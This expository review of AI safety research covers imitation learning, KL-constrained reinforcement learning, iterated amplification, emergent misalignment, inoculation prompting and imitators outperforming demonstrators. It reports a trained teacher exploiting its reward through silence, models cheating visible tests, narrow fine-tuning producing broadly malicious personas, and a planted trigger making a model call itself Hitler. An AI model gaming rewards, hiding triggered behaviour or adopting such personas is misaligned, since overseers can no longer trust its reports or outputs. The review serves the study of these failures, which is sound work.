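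To see whether a real model shows anything similar, they used the openly available Mixtral-8x7B to write both sides of a conversation between a teacher and a student. They trained the teacher with reinforcement learning, using a separate program to reward it for positive sentiment in each student reply. A fixed penalty per token was hard to tune because the reward from a good enough strategy outweighed it, so they built a firm KL budget of 10 or 20 nats per 256-token conversation into the policy.

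The teacher learned to say nothing, because an empty student reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, and short turns left room for more replies. With 20 nats, the teacher used some on the first few silences, after which the model predicted more silence and continuing the pattern used almost none. It also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more turns. With 10 nats, it was silent only some of the time. When GPT-3.5-turbo compared transcripts, it preferred the untrained teacher to the 10-nat one in 85 per cent of cases and to the 20-nat one in 89 per cent.

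A 10-nat budget can make a pattern certain only if the base model gives it a probability of at least one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would repeatedly answer remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" with silence, so the trained teacher was probably more than 10 nats from real people. Silence was at least as frequent in longer conversations with the same total budget, even though the divergence per token was lower. Total divergence is therefore a better figure for developers to watch than divergence per token.

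This is good evidence that optimization can exploit simple patterns to which an imitator assigns too much probability. It does not confirm the theorem's more worrying part, that a capable system's highest-reward behaviour would itself be simple enough to exploit in this way. The teacher's silence is also not a catastrophe.

### An imitator that asks when it is unsure

The remedy Cohen and colleagues propose builds on an earlier design from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022). Previous guarantees assumed that the learner could start again after each run. This paper considers a setting without resets, like that of a learner driver who has only one car. The learner has to learn while acting, and the demonstrator is available to take over a decision.

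The imitator keeps a list of candidate models of the demonstrator, each with a weight. When the demonstrator acts, it multiplies each weight by the probability that candidate gave to the action. It then ranks the candidates and takes seriously each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that candidate and all those above it. For every possible action, it uses the lowest probability that any of these top candidates gives. Suppose two remain for an assistant that handles email:

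| | Reply | Forward | Delete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| Candidate B | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| Imitator acting alone | 80% | 10% | 0% |

The bottom row adds up to 90 per cent. In the remaining 10 per cent of cases, the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose. It never deletes an email on its own, because under one serious candidate, the demonstrator wouldn't.

Let w be the starting weight of the candidate that describes the demonstrator correctly. With probability at least 1 − α/w, that candidate stays in the top group forever, and the imitator then never takes an action on its own more often than the demonstrator would. The demonstrator's choices when asked add a little to how often each action is taken. If A is correct, the system forwards 10 per cent of emails on its own and another 1 per cent when the demonstrator chooses, for a total of 11 per cent. In general,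 if the imitator asks with probability θ, no action is more than 1 + θ times as likely as it would be under the demonstrator.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that questions become rare. With N possible actions, the expected sum of θ³ over all time is at most

s = N α⁻³ (24/w + 12)

Since this is finite, θ cannot stay above any fixed level, although the questions may never stop. The KL divergence from imitator to demonstrator over t steps grows at most in proportion to t^(2/3), so the average per step falls towards zero.

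They also bound the probability that the imitator causes an event the demonstrator would be unlikely to cause. If the demonstrator would cause it within t steps with probability p, the imitator's probability is at most about t²s/[log(t²s/27p)]³, leaving out a smaller correction. The bound goes to zero with p, but extremely slowly. With three actions, w = 0.01 and α = 0.001, s is about 7 trillion, and the bound is useful only for events that are astronomically improbable under the demonstrator. But if the demonstrator would never cause an event, the imitator never causes it either, as long as the correct candidate stays in the top group.

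Performance can be far better than the formula suggests. In a toy example, a travel agent recommends restaurants to three clients, who quit if the recommendations stop matching their tastes. The imitator began with about half a million candidates. Over 20 runs, it queried the agent for an average of about 487 of roughly 12,300 recommendations, or 4 per cent, and no client quit.

The toy example relies on conditions that may not hold with real people. The list of candidates has to include the true demonstrator, and someone has to choose α without knowing w. The demonstrator must also be able to answer before the situation changes, which is easier when booking a restaurant than when a car is skidding.

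### Optimizing within a cautious base policy

On its own, this imitator only matches the demonstrator. Cohen and colleagues use its cautious probabilities, without the questions, as the base policy for reinforcement learning. When the correct candidate is in the top group, these probabilities are never higher than the demonstrator's. Lowering the base policy's probabilities can only increase another policy's KL divergence from it. Any policy within 10 nats of the cautious base is therefore also within 10 nats of the demonstrator, and anything the demonstrator would never do keeps a probability of zero. Cohen and colleagues describe this as moving from "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" to "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

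The replacement fixes the gap between the model and the person, but not the weakness of KL budgets. If the real demonstrator would cause a harm one time in a million, a budget of 6.2 nats may still allow it half the time. The guarantee is useful for acts the demonstrators would never attempt, such as seizing control of their own supervision.

Nobody has tested the proposal on a language model, because nobody knows how to compute the cautious probabilities at that scale. Several separately trained models could replace the list of candidates, and the imitator could ask for help when they disagree. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the models cover every serious possibility. The candidates may also disagree so much that no policy fits within the budget, and the system must then stop and ask for help. A limit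 that excludes radically inhuman behaviour may also exclude some superhuman achievements. Cohen and colleagues expect "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance" from the approach and offer no route to the best possible performance.

### Improving the demonstrator instead

A KL limit holds the demonstrators fixed and restricts how far the system may move from them. Christiano's iterated amplification improves the demonstrators and keeps imitating. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, let a human expert use several copies of the current system as assistants, then train the system to predict the answers this group gives. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* writes the cycle as

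A[n+1] = Distil(Amplify(H, A[n]))

where H is the human, A[n] is the system after round n, Amplify combines them, and Distil trains a faster imitation of the result.

Suppose someone asks a human to identify the largest risks in a hundred-page design. The human asks assistants about separate parts and combines their answers. At first the assistants answer at random, so the human is effectively working alone and can answer only simple questions. Once the system has learned those answers, the human can delegate simple questions to it and answer slightly harder ones, which the system then learns. If each answer draws on five subanswers, the tenth system approximates a hierarchy of about 2.4 million consultations with the human. With exact imitation, the demonstrations would be both a floor and a ceiling on the system's performance in every round, but the demonstrator would be better each time.

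Christiano and colleagues tested amplification on five artificial tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64. A hand-written program broke up the questions in place of a human. Amplification learned the tasks almost as quickly as training on correct answers did, using about twice the computation per question. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to break up a question, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. The experiments show that learning can remain stable while its target keeps improving. They did not test whether people can break up real scientific or political questions in the same way.

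Safety has to carry over from one round to the next by induction. If the current system is safe, the group made up of the human and copies of that system must also be safe, and more capable than a single copy. The new system must then imitate the group closely enough to behave the same way, including on the subquestions the new system will receive in the next round.

In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, which includes Christiano's replies, MIRI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky disputes the first step. He argues that good people can operate the parts of a machine without any of them understanding its overall purpose, and that their goodness then has no influence on what it does. His example is a chain of assistants who each work for one day, just long enough to learn algebra, and who together have to invent an advanced method for training neural networks. If they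 succeed by following steps they don't understand, none of them can tell whether the result serves a good purpose. Christiano agrees that safe parts can add up to an unsafe whole. He replies that the danger comes from particular kinds of optimization, and that the method works only if the group can become more capable without them. He thinks they disagree about how far people can break up intellectual work, and proposes settling this by experiment.

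The second step depends on how the imitation falls short. Yudkowsky accepts that an exact copy of a trustworthy person would be as trustworthy as the original, and that a slightly less intelligent copy would probably be fine. But a copy that merely passes for the person in conversation could still have flaws people can't detect. For instance, it might write a program that solves a Rubik's Cube as requested but also secretly transmits radio signals. Christiano does not expect perfect imitation either. He wants the amplified group, which should be more capable than the system in training, to inspect that system's internal workings, and he wants additional methods for finding situations where it would behave badly. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version in which the group checks the system whenever the target of imitation changes.

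Without such checks, small errors can accumulate quickly. Suppose each answer draws on five subanswers, a new error enters one answer in 1,000, and any error in a subanswer ruins the answer above it. If errors are independent, the share of wrong answers rises over five rounds from 0.1 per cent to 0.6, 3.1, 14 and then 54 per cent. If the human catches 90 per cent of wrong subanswers, the share instead levels off at about 0.2 per cent. The threshold is a catch rate of 80 per cent, below which each round passes on more errors than it received.

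The assistants' errors are unlikely to be independent, because the assistants are copies of one system and tend to be wrong about the same things. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that they are right. Deliberate deception would be harder to catch than a random slip. In *Prize for probable problems*, Christiano says that errors which amplification magnifies and people cannot easily control might defeat his own approach. Another possible obstacle he lists is that some important parts of human thinking may be too large to learn safely from a person, yet impossible to break up safely.

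## Experiments on whether imitators copy their demonstrators' flaws

In theory, a close imitator should commit a fault about as often as its demonstrators do. Experiments have found such copying, but they have also found faults that were not copied. Training a model on examples of one narrow fault can cause faults in behaviour that the examples never showed, and training it on correct demonstrations can create a fault that no demonstrator had. Developers cannot fix this second kind of fault by removing bad examples.

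### Falsehoods that people repeat

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote the 817 questions in *TruthfulQA*, which some people answer wrongly because of a popular misconception. They call a false answer an imitative falsehood if it is likely under the distribution of the training text. One example is GPT-3's claim that coughing can help stop a heart attack. GPT-3 also answered 14,812 when asked for 1241 × 123, which is 152,643. That error is not an imitative falsehood, because the model made it through not having learned to multiply, and nothing in the training objective favours it over the correct answer.

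The best model Lin and colleagues tested, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, avoided false statements on 58 per cent of the questions, while a person did so on 94 per cent. Larger models were generally less truthful. When the question was what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3's answer was a description of a mirror, and the largest's was seven years of bad luck. The scoring counts "No comment" as truthful, which favours small models whose answers contain little information, but larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version. Larger models did better when Lin and colleagues turned each question into ordinary trivia by changing one to three words, so odd phrasing does not explain the failures. Imitation probably explains many of them.

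The 58 per cent does not measure how often models err on everyday questions, because Lin and colleagues selected 437 of the 817 questions by discarding those that GPT-3 consistently answered correctly. The human score came from one person with internet access, who was better informed than many of the web writers the models had learned from. A model can therefore fall far short of that person and still be as accurate as its demonstrators. The models also answered at temperature zero, so a model that had learned a misconception shared by most writers would repeat it every time.

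These scores are now out of date. The GPT models in the main test were trained only to predict text, and Lin and colleagues expected fine-tuning for truthfulness to help more than making the models larger. Fine-tuned models released soon afterwards did better, though still well below the person's score.

### Bugs that follow bugs

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) reports a similar effect in Codex, a set of models that OpenAI trained on public code. The researchers gave Codex a programming task preceded by three solved examples, which were either all correct or all subtly wrong, with errors such as counting one item too few. Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples, and the gap was larger for bigger models. Instructing Codex to write correct code helped only a little.

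A good predictor should behave this way, since a file that already contains bugs probably contains more. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), a study of tasks on which larger models do worse, classes the result as unwanted imitation. It also reports that larger models still wrote more correct code overall, even after buggy examples, though those examples reduced their performance by a larger proportion.

Another possible explanation is that buggy prompts are unusual and confuse the model. The Codex researchers thought this unlikely, because public code is full of such bugs. A later test, *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023), put the bug in a half-written function that the model had to finish. Success rates for four models fell from between 41 and 55 per cent to between 0.5 and 3 per cent, lower than when they wrote the function from scratch. The paper conjectures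 that the models overlook the small change and carry on as if the code were right. In this test, the model had to work around the bug to succeed. The Codex test is better evidence of imitation because its bugs were in other, finished tasks and did not stop the model from answering correctly.

Both tests are old for this field. Codex solved 28.8 per cent of the test problems in one attempt, and current models solve nearly all of them, so the size of the gap in 2021 is a poor guide to the size of any gap today.

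### Filters, labels and instructions

The Codex paper proposed removing buggy code from the training data, or labelling code by quality and asking for high-quality code, but did not test either remedy on this problem. Its closest experiment was further training on functions that had passed tests. This raised the success rate on one attempt by an average of 6.5 percentage points, although some of that gain probably came from training on the same kind of problem as in the evaluation.

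Korbak and colleagues (2023) tested labels in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. An automatic scorer marked pieces of the training text as good or bad, and the researchers later asked the trained model for good text. In small models, this reduced unwanted output, such as insults and personal information, by up to a factor of ten. Unlike filtering, labelling still lets the model learn vocabulary and facts from the text marked bad.

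Inoculation prompting replaces the label with an instruction. The training prompts explicitly ask for the unwanted behaviour, and the request is dropped when the model is used. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a model on programs that cheated by returning the one value that a visible test expected. When the training prompts asked for programs that would pass only that test, the model cheated less afterwards. With two of the four wordings they tried, it wrote more correct programs than before training, even though every training example was a cheat.

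They also used human demonstrations, about 24,000 Reddit replies selected for being both persuasive and abusive. Four of the five training prompts that asked for abuse made the model's later replies less abusive than a safety instruction added only at the time of use did. But the method is sensitive to wording. In an experiment on flattery, the training prompt told the model to behave as if the user's solution was correct, and replacing "Behave" with "Respond" removed much of the benefit.

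### Human errors in chess and judgment

Some researchers deliberately build chess programs that copy human mistakes. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced Maia, a program meant to play like people at a chosen level, because weakening an ordinary chess engine does not produce human-like play. *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (2025) describes Maia as a neural network that learned from games on the website Lichess and chooses moves without searching ahead.

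Maia picks the same move as the human player more than half the time, though chess offers over 30 moves per turn on average. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) found most of the human biases it looked for in Maia's play. Maia favoured captures and checks, and it made fewer moves at the edges of the board than Leela, a strong engine. But it did not show the human reluctance to retreat. *Maia-2* (2024), which describes a single model for players of different strengths, reports that every version predicts bad moves less well than good ones, because bad moves are more random. An imitator can therefore learn an error that many players make in the same position more easily than one player's slip.

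Language models also show some human biases, such as preferring a treatment with a 90 per cent survival rate to one with a 10 per cent mortality rate. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) asked whether these biases come from pre-training or fine-tuning. They fine-tuned two pre-trained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two datasets, and repeated each of the four combinations three times with different random seeds. For each of 32 biases, they scored how far a loaded wording moved the model's answers. A positive score meant the answers moved in the direction typical of people.

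Models with the same pre-training resembled each other more than models with the same fine-tuning data. Across all the biases, models from different pre-trained bases were 12 per cent further apart than models from the same base. For fine-tuning datasets, the difference was 4 per cent. The same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned.

The difference is small, and "pre-training" here covers architecture as well as text, since OLMo and T5 differ in both. Fine-tuning clearly mattered too. Itzhak and colleagues list scores before and after fine-tuning for three biases. No model scored above 0.09 before fine-tuning, while scores reached 0.53 afterward. They interpret this as fine-tuning bringing out a latent tendency. On two of the three biases, however, fine-tuned OLMo scored −0.13 and −0.32, the opposite direction from people, so whatever tendency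 it got from pre-training was not a simple copy of a human bias.

### When a narrow fault spreads

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code and no warning to the user. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

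Two control experiments help to explain this effect. Training on secure answers to the same requests did not produce it. Training on the same insecure code also did not produce it on the standard questions if the user had asked for the code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. The effect therefore depended on what the code implied about whoever wrote it, not only on the code being insecure.

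According to the leading account, pre-training teaches a model to write as many kinds of author, and fine-tuning changes how much weight each one gets. Suppose a model starts with odds of 1 to 10,000 that the author of its answers is malicious. A helpful author leaves an unannounced security hole in 2 per cent of programs and a malicious one in 60 per cent, so each insecure example multiplies the odds by 30. After three examples, the odds are 2.7 to 1 in favour of a malicious author, who would also give bad medical advice, so the model becomes more likely to give it too. If a teacher asked for the insecure code, both authors would supply it, so the examples would leave the odds unchanged. Neural networks don't carry out this calculation, and the experiments used thousands of examples, but giving more weight to a malicious author reduces the log loss on all the insecure examples at once.

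Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found evidence for this account in GPT-4o's internal activity. They used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a network's activity into separate features, to compare the model before and after training on bad advice. One feature that became more active responds, in ordinary text, to quotations from morally dubious characters. Artificially strengthening this feature made the original model misbehave, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave better. The effect also appeared when Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward bad answers, so it is not specific to imitation.

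Others have reproduced the effect in open models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026), four models trained on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice gave misaligned answers 17 to 35 per cent of the time. Strengthening a single feature in one of these models, before any harmful training, raised its rate of misaligned answers to 62 per cent. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on risky financial data raised its rate from 0 to 40.7 per cent. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues could partly predict how badly a model would answer each question from its internal activity before the narrow training, as one would expect if the characters were already in the model.

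One result is harder to explain on this account. In a second paper titled *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) produced some emergent misalignment by training a model on eccentric tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. They suggest that the model still treats such answers as a sign of ill intent, but it is hard to see why eccentric tastes would be one.

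### Stopping the spread

Removing bad examples works only if developers remove enough of them. Wang and colleagues varied the share of bad examples in a dataset of fixed size, and misalignment appeared once 25 per cent of the health advice, or 75 per cent of the code, was bad. The feature for dubious characters was already more active when 5 per cent of the examples were bad, although the model still passed every behavioural test at that level.

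Passing those tests can be misleading. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) repeated the standard questions with cues from the training data, such as an instruction to format the answer as a Python string. The table gives the share of misaligned answers.

| Training | Model | Standard questions | With cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat | GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
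| 90% insecure code, 10% harmless chat | GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | GPT-4o | near zero | 0.41% |
| Insecure code requested for a legitimate purpose | GPT-4.1 | near zero | 7.1% |

In another test, a fifth of the training data consisted of poisonous fish recipes and the rest of safe recipes without fish. Mixing in the safe recipes taught the model to misbehave selectively, depending on whether the prompt was related to fish. None of its answers were misaligned when someone was bored on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent were when the person was bored on a fishing trip.

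Retraining on good examples worked better. Wang and colleagues reduced misalignment to 0.1 per cent on their questions with only about 120 secure programs, and the table shows that little misalignment remained after 10,000 chats, even with cues. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) caution in *An Emergent Mirage* that such recoveries may be partly an artefact. They reproduced emergent misalignment, but most of the rapid recovery vanished once they controlled for answer length.

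If models infer a malicious author from bad examples, inoculation prompting should work, because an instruction to misbehave gives another explanation for the examples. Tan and colleagues added the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts, which almost eliminated the emergent misalignment caused by training on insecure code, cheating on tests and eccentric tastes. But the models trained on insecure code still copied that flaw, writing insecure code when nobody asked for it.

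Inoculation prompting can also leave behind a trigger for the behaviour it suppresses. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 harmless-looking personal answers that matched Hitler's biography, mixed with ordinary data. When they then asked its name in the same distinctive format as those answers, it identified itself as Hitler 31 per cent of the time. When they trained with an inoculation prompt about adopting an unexpected character when role-playing, seven of ten models identified themselves as Hitler in at most 1 per cent of replies. But the rate was close to 100 per cent when the training prompt was present again, and even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters often triggered the behaviour.

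Training a model on its own answers instead of another model's reduced this problem but did not remove it. When tested with the prompt used in training, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned replies 11.6 per cent of the time after training on its own deliberately wrong trivia answers, and 21.6 per cent after training on another model's.

### Do human mistakes spread in the same way?

Nearly all of this evidence comes from machine-written examples. Vetter and colleagues know of no case where fine-tuning on human-written data produced emergent misalignment.

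Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on faulty human data, including 6,000 vulnerable functions from public software and about 5,000 poor answers to mathematics questions. Some of the models gave misaligned answers, but they were also becoming incoherent. Among models that stayed coherent, fewer than 1 per cent of answers were misaligned. Harmless human data did almost as much damage as faulty human data, and the model's internal feature for dubious characters showed little activity. When GPT-4o lightly reworded the human answers, misalignment and incoherence both decreased, which suggests that the unfamiliar style was disrupting the model.

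Vetter and colleagues started from web documents that strongly activated the harmful features, many of them about villains and domination. They added a suitable question to each document and tidied the text into an answer. The highest rate of misalignment this produced was 4.6 per cent, in a model that was incoherent in 32 per cent of its answers. When another model wrote new questions and answers based on the same documents, the rate rose to 10.4 per cent, with less than 10 per cent incoherence. Question-and-answer pairs written the same way from random documents gave 4.0 per cent, so both the subject matter and the form contributed.

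This is somewhat reassuring about ordinary human demonstrations, but it isn't a clean negative result, because the models often broke down before they could show a coherent change of character. The account of authors does predict a weaker effect from honest mistakes. A programmer who overlooks a security hole gives evidence of carelessness, while a machine told to produce subtly harmful advice writes like a saboteur. Developers have less reason to be reassured when their demonstrations come from another model, as many now do.

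### Correct demonstrations, wrong imitator

A person who knows when an obscure chemist was born can write a correct answer for a model to copy. If the model does not know the date, it may learn to state a date whether or not it knows one, even though the demonstrator was honest and right. Causal confusion, in which a learner picks up the wrong cue from good driving, is another fault the demonstrator does not share.

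In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman and colleagues first asked a model factual questions many times to find out which answers it already knew. They then fine-tuned it on correct answers, varying the share that were new to it. The model learned the new facts more slowly than it learned to give answers it already knew. As it learned the new facts, it made more mistakes on other questions, including ones it could previously answer, and the increase was roughly proportional to the number of new facts learned.

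Stopping training early avoided most of the damage, because the model had not yet memorized the new facts. Filtering out the unfamiliar examples also protected it, although the filter removes true statements and has to be specific to each model. Replacing the answers to those examples with "I don't know" helped too. The experiments covered short factual questions and one main model, so the size of the effect may differ for long answers or for models that can look things up.

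Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that guessing starts even earlier. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out one it has not learned. But text about birthdays nearly always gives a date, so a model that matches the text will give one too. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a pre-trained model's error rate on such facts is at least about the share of them that appear only once in its training data. If a fifth of the birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthday questions wrong, even if every date in the data is correct.

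Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but most tests discourage it. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, any guess with some chance of being right is worth making. Kalai and colleagues propose announcing a confidence level t and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each mistake. A guess that is right with probability c is then worth

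c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only when c is greater than t. With t at 75 per cent, a mistake costs three points. A model that is 80 per cent sure gains 0.2 points on average by answering, and one that is 50 per cent sure loses a full point. This is a theoretical argument, and the paper does not measure how much the change would reduce guessing in a trained model.

### Faults that graders share with demonstrators

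Researchers can count only the flaws they recognize. If 40 of TruthfulQA's 817 reference answers repeated a mistake that its authors share with most people who write on the web, a perfectly truthful model would score 95 per cent, while a model that copied the mistake could score 100. Lin and colleagues had an outsider check a sample of the answers, and the outsider disagreed with 7 per cent of them. But this check would have missed any mistake the outsider shared.

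Automatic judges have the same limitation. Most of the experiments on emergent misalignment use a language model to grade the answers. Vetter and colleagues point to an earlier study in which such a judge agreed with two human annotators on more than 90 per cent of answers. That agreement shows the judge can replace human graders, but it would probably also miss the flaws they miss.

Some experiments can detect some flaws even when the graders share them. A test for framing effects only has to show that a model answers two equivalent questions differently, so the tester needn't know which answer is right. In chess, an engine stronger than any person can identify mistakes that every human player makes. Neither method would reveal a consistent moral or political error that demonstrators and graders share. The Codex paper described aligning models on tasks that are hard for human labellers as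 an open research problem.

The remedies also depend on someone noticing the fault. Filtering requires a way to detect bad examples, and quality labels require a scorer. When Tan and colleagues compared inoculation prompts for insecure code, only those that described the bad behaviour worked. A similar prompt without the description had no effect.

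## Experiments on whether imitators can outperform their demonstrators

An exact copy of one person does no better than that person on average. An imitator that outperforms its demonstrators must therefore have copied them inexactly, combined several of them, or learned from something besides their behaviour. Occasionally succeeding where a demonstrator fails does not make an imitator better overall. In *Does Imitation Learning Preserve Temporal Robustness in Dexterous Manipulation?* (2026), a robot that imitated a scripted controller succeeded in 11 episodes where the controller failed, yet at normal speed the two succeeded equally often.

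### Statistical models of expert judges

The oldest evidence comes from psychology. *Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) reanalysed the judgements of 29 clinical psychologists. Each had rated 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic, using only each patient's 11 scores on a personality questionnaire. For each psychologist, Goldberg found the weighted sum of the 11 scores that best predicted that psychologist's ratings. Goldberg did not use the patients' real diagnoses to choose the weights.

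The psychologists' ratings had an average correlation of 0.28 with the real diagnoses, compared with 0.31 for the models' predictions. 86 per cent of the models were more accurate than the psychologists they imitated. When Goldberg built the models from a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, the figure was still 72 per cent.

Goldberg's explanation is that people get bored, tired and distracted, so they rate the same profile differently on different days, while a weighted sum always gives the same answer. His analysis splits a judge's accuracy into two parts:

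accuracy of judge = accuracy of model × consistency + extra

Consistency is the correlation between the judge's ratings and the model's predictions, and the extra term is the accuracy the judge gains from patterns that a weighted sum cannot represent. The typical psychologist's consistency was 0.77, and multiplying the model's accuracy of 0.31 by that gives 0.24. The subtler patterns added about 0.05, which still left the psychologist less accurate than the model.

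In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) questioned how much of this success came from the judges' expertise. He and Corrigan had compared the models with weighted sums that used random weights, fixing only whether each item counted for or against the outcome. The table gives average correlations with the true outcome.

| Task | Judges | Models of judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
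|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Student grades, Illinois judges | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Student grades, Oregon judges | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later ratings by faculty | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

Models with random weights did about as well as models with the judges' own weights, and models with equal weights did better. This suggests that the experts' useful contribution was knowing which variables to consider and whether each should raise or lower the prediction. It also suggests that the models outperformed the experts largely because people are bad at adding up the variables, a step the researchers had built into the model.

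Neither explanation helps when the judges share a mistake. *Judgmental Bootstrapping* (2020) describes a 1917 study in which experts rated 500 ears of corn to predict the size of the crop. The experts largely agreed with one another. A model of a typical expert closely matched their predictions but correlated only weakly with the actual yield.

### Chess models that beat the players they learned from

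A language model differs from a weighted sum in that it can reproduce a demonstrator's inconsistency, because it learns a probability for every possible choice. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, asked when such a model can outperform every one of its demonstrators. Take k experts, and let a randomly chosen one answer each question, with equal chances for all. A learner with unlimited data then matches the average of their k distributions. Since an average score depends linearly on the probabilities,

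score of exact copy = (1/k) × (sum of the experts' scores) ≤ best expert's score

Under these assumptions, no amount of data or computing power changes that.

A model that imitates several experts can outperform all of them when its sampling temperature is lowered. Suppose two players each find the right move 40 per cent of the time and otherwise make one particular mistake, different from the other player's. A model that imitates both learns their average distribution, which gives 40 per cent to the right move and 30 per cent to each mistake. At a temperature near zero, the model almost always chooses the most probable move, so it is almost always right, although each player was usually wrong. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a majority vote among the experts. They prove that the model can beat the best expert at some low temperature if and only if it would do so by always choosing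 the most probable answer.

They tested this on about a billion chess games played on Lichess between January and October 2023. They trained transformers with 50 million parameters on games by players rated at most 1000, 1300 or 1500. The models received each game as a string of characters, with no board, rules or player ratings, and learned to predict the next character. Each model then played 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess engine, at three reduced levels. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

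At a temperature of 0.001, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both played at a rating of around 1500, but at ordinary temperatures they did not significantly exceed their caps. The model capped at 1500 did not exceed its cap at any temperature.

The improvement came mainly from a few critical positions. In 100 games by the model capped at 1000, the lower temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, but by more than 5 points in some positions. It also raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's preferred move from 23 to 30 per cent. This fits the idea that weak players mostly play reasonable moves and lose through occasional blunders, which a vote removes.

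Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third model failed to improve because stronger players' choices vary less, which leaves less for voting to correct. In positions common enough to measure, mostly openings and endgames, moves did vary less in the datasets with higher caps. They say that a 1000-rated player resembles a noisy 1500-rated one, but a 1500-rated player does not resemble a noisy 2000-rated one. Three models are limited evidence for this explanation. Another possibility is that a small network that never sees the board may be unable to play much above 1500, whatever data it is trained on. Training a larger network on the same games would help distinguish the two explanations.

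Zhang and colleagues also found that lower temperatures helped in another field, improving several language models' answers to questions about Wikipedia passages. But they did not compare the models with the people who wrote the training data.

### Scattered mistakes and shared ones

Whether a vote helps depends on how the demonstrators' mistakes are distributed. The table shows how often a model that copies the demonstrators exactly chooses the right move after its sampling temperature is lowered.

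| Demonstrators' choices | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% right, four different mistakes at 10% each | 60% | 90% | 100% |
| 30% right, seven different mistakes at 10% each | 30% | 56% | 100% |
| 40% right, 60% make the same mistake | 40% | 31% | 0% |

In the second row, most demonstrators are wrong, yet the model is always right because no single mistake is as common as the right move. In the third row, the demonstrators are right more often than in the second, but the model is always wrong because one mistake is more common than the right move. A low temperature can therefore make a model either more or less accurate than its demonstrators. We can't tell which has happened from the model's probabilities, because a common mistake gets a high probability just as a common correct move does.

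Sampling at a low temperature suits chess because bad moves are harder to predict than good ones, as Maia's developers found. With popular misconceptions, the wrong answer is easier to predict than the right one. A low temperature can improve or worsen conduct. In the email example, it nearly removed a rare lie but made a common one more frequent.

### Combining what different people know

The proof that an exact copy cannot beat the best expert assumes that every expert is equally likely to answer every question, but real writers choose their subjects. Suppose a lawyer and a doctor are each right 90 per cent of the time in their own field and 50 per cent in the other's, so each averages 70 per cent over both. If each writes 90 per cent of the text in their own field, an exact copy of the combined text is right in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 86 per cent of cases, which beats both of them at an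 ordinary sampling temperature. If both wrote equally about the two fields, the copy would be right in 70 per cent of cases.

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call this skill selection. They distinguish it from skill denoising, which is the majority vote, and from skill generalization, in which a model combines facts from several experts to answer a question that none of them could. They prove that selection between two experts works only if the better expert on a question also tends to be the one more likely to write about it.

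To test all three, Abreu and colleagues kept the structure of a real database of facts but replaced the names with fictional ones, so that a pre-trained model could not already know the answers. Simulated experts, each with their own mixture of true and false beliefs, wrote paragraphs about the fictional people and places. The researchers then fine-tuned language models on these paragraphs and asked the models to complete facts.

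In the denoising test, every expert knew a random 20 per cent of the facts and was wrong about the rest. A GPT-2 model trained on 100 such experts answered more than 80 per cent of questions correctly when it always chose its most probable answer. At temperature 1, its accuracy was close to the experts' 20 per cent. Choosing the most probable answer works because about 20 experts give the correct answer to each question, while the other 80 spread their errors over different wrong answers.

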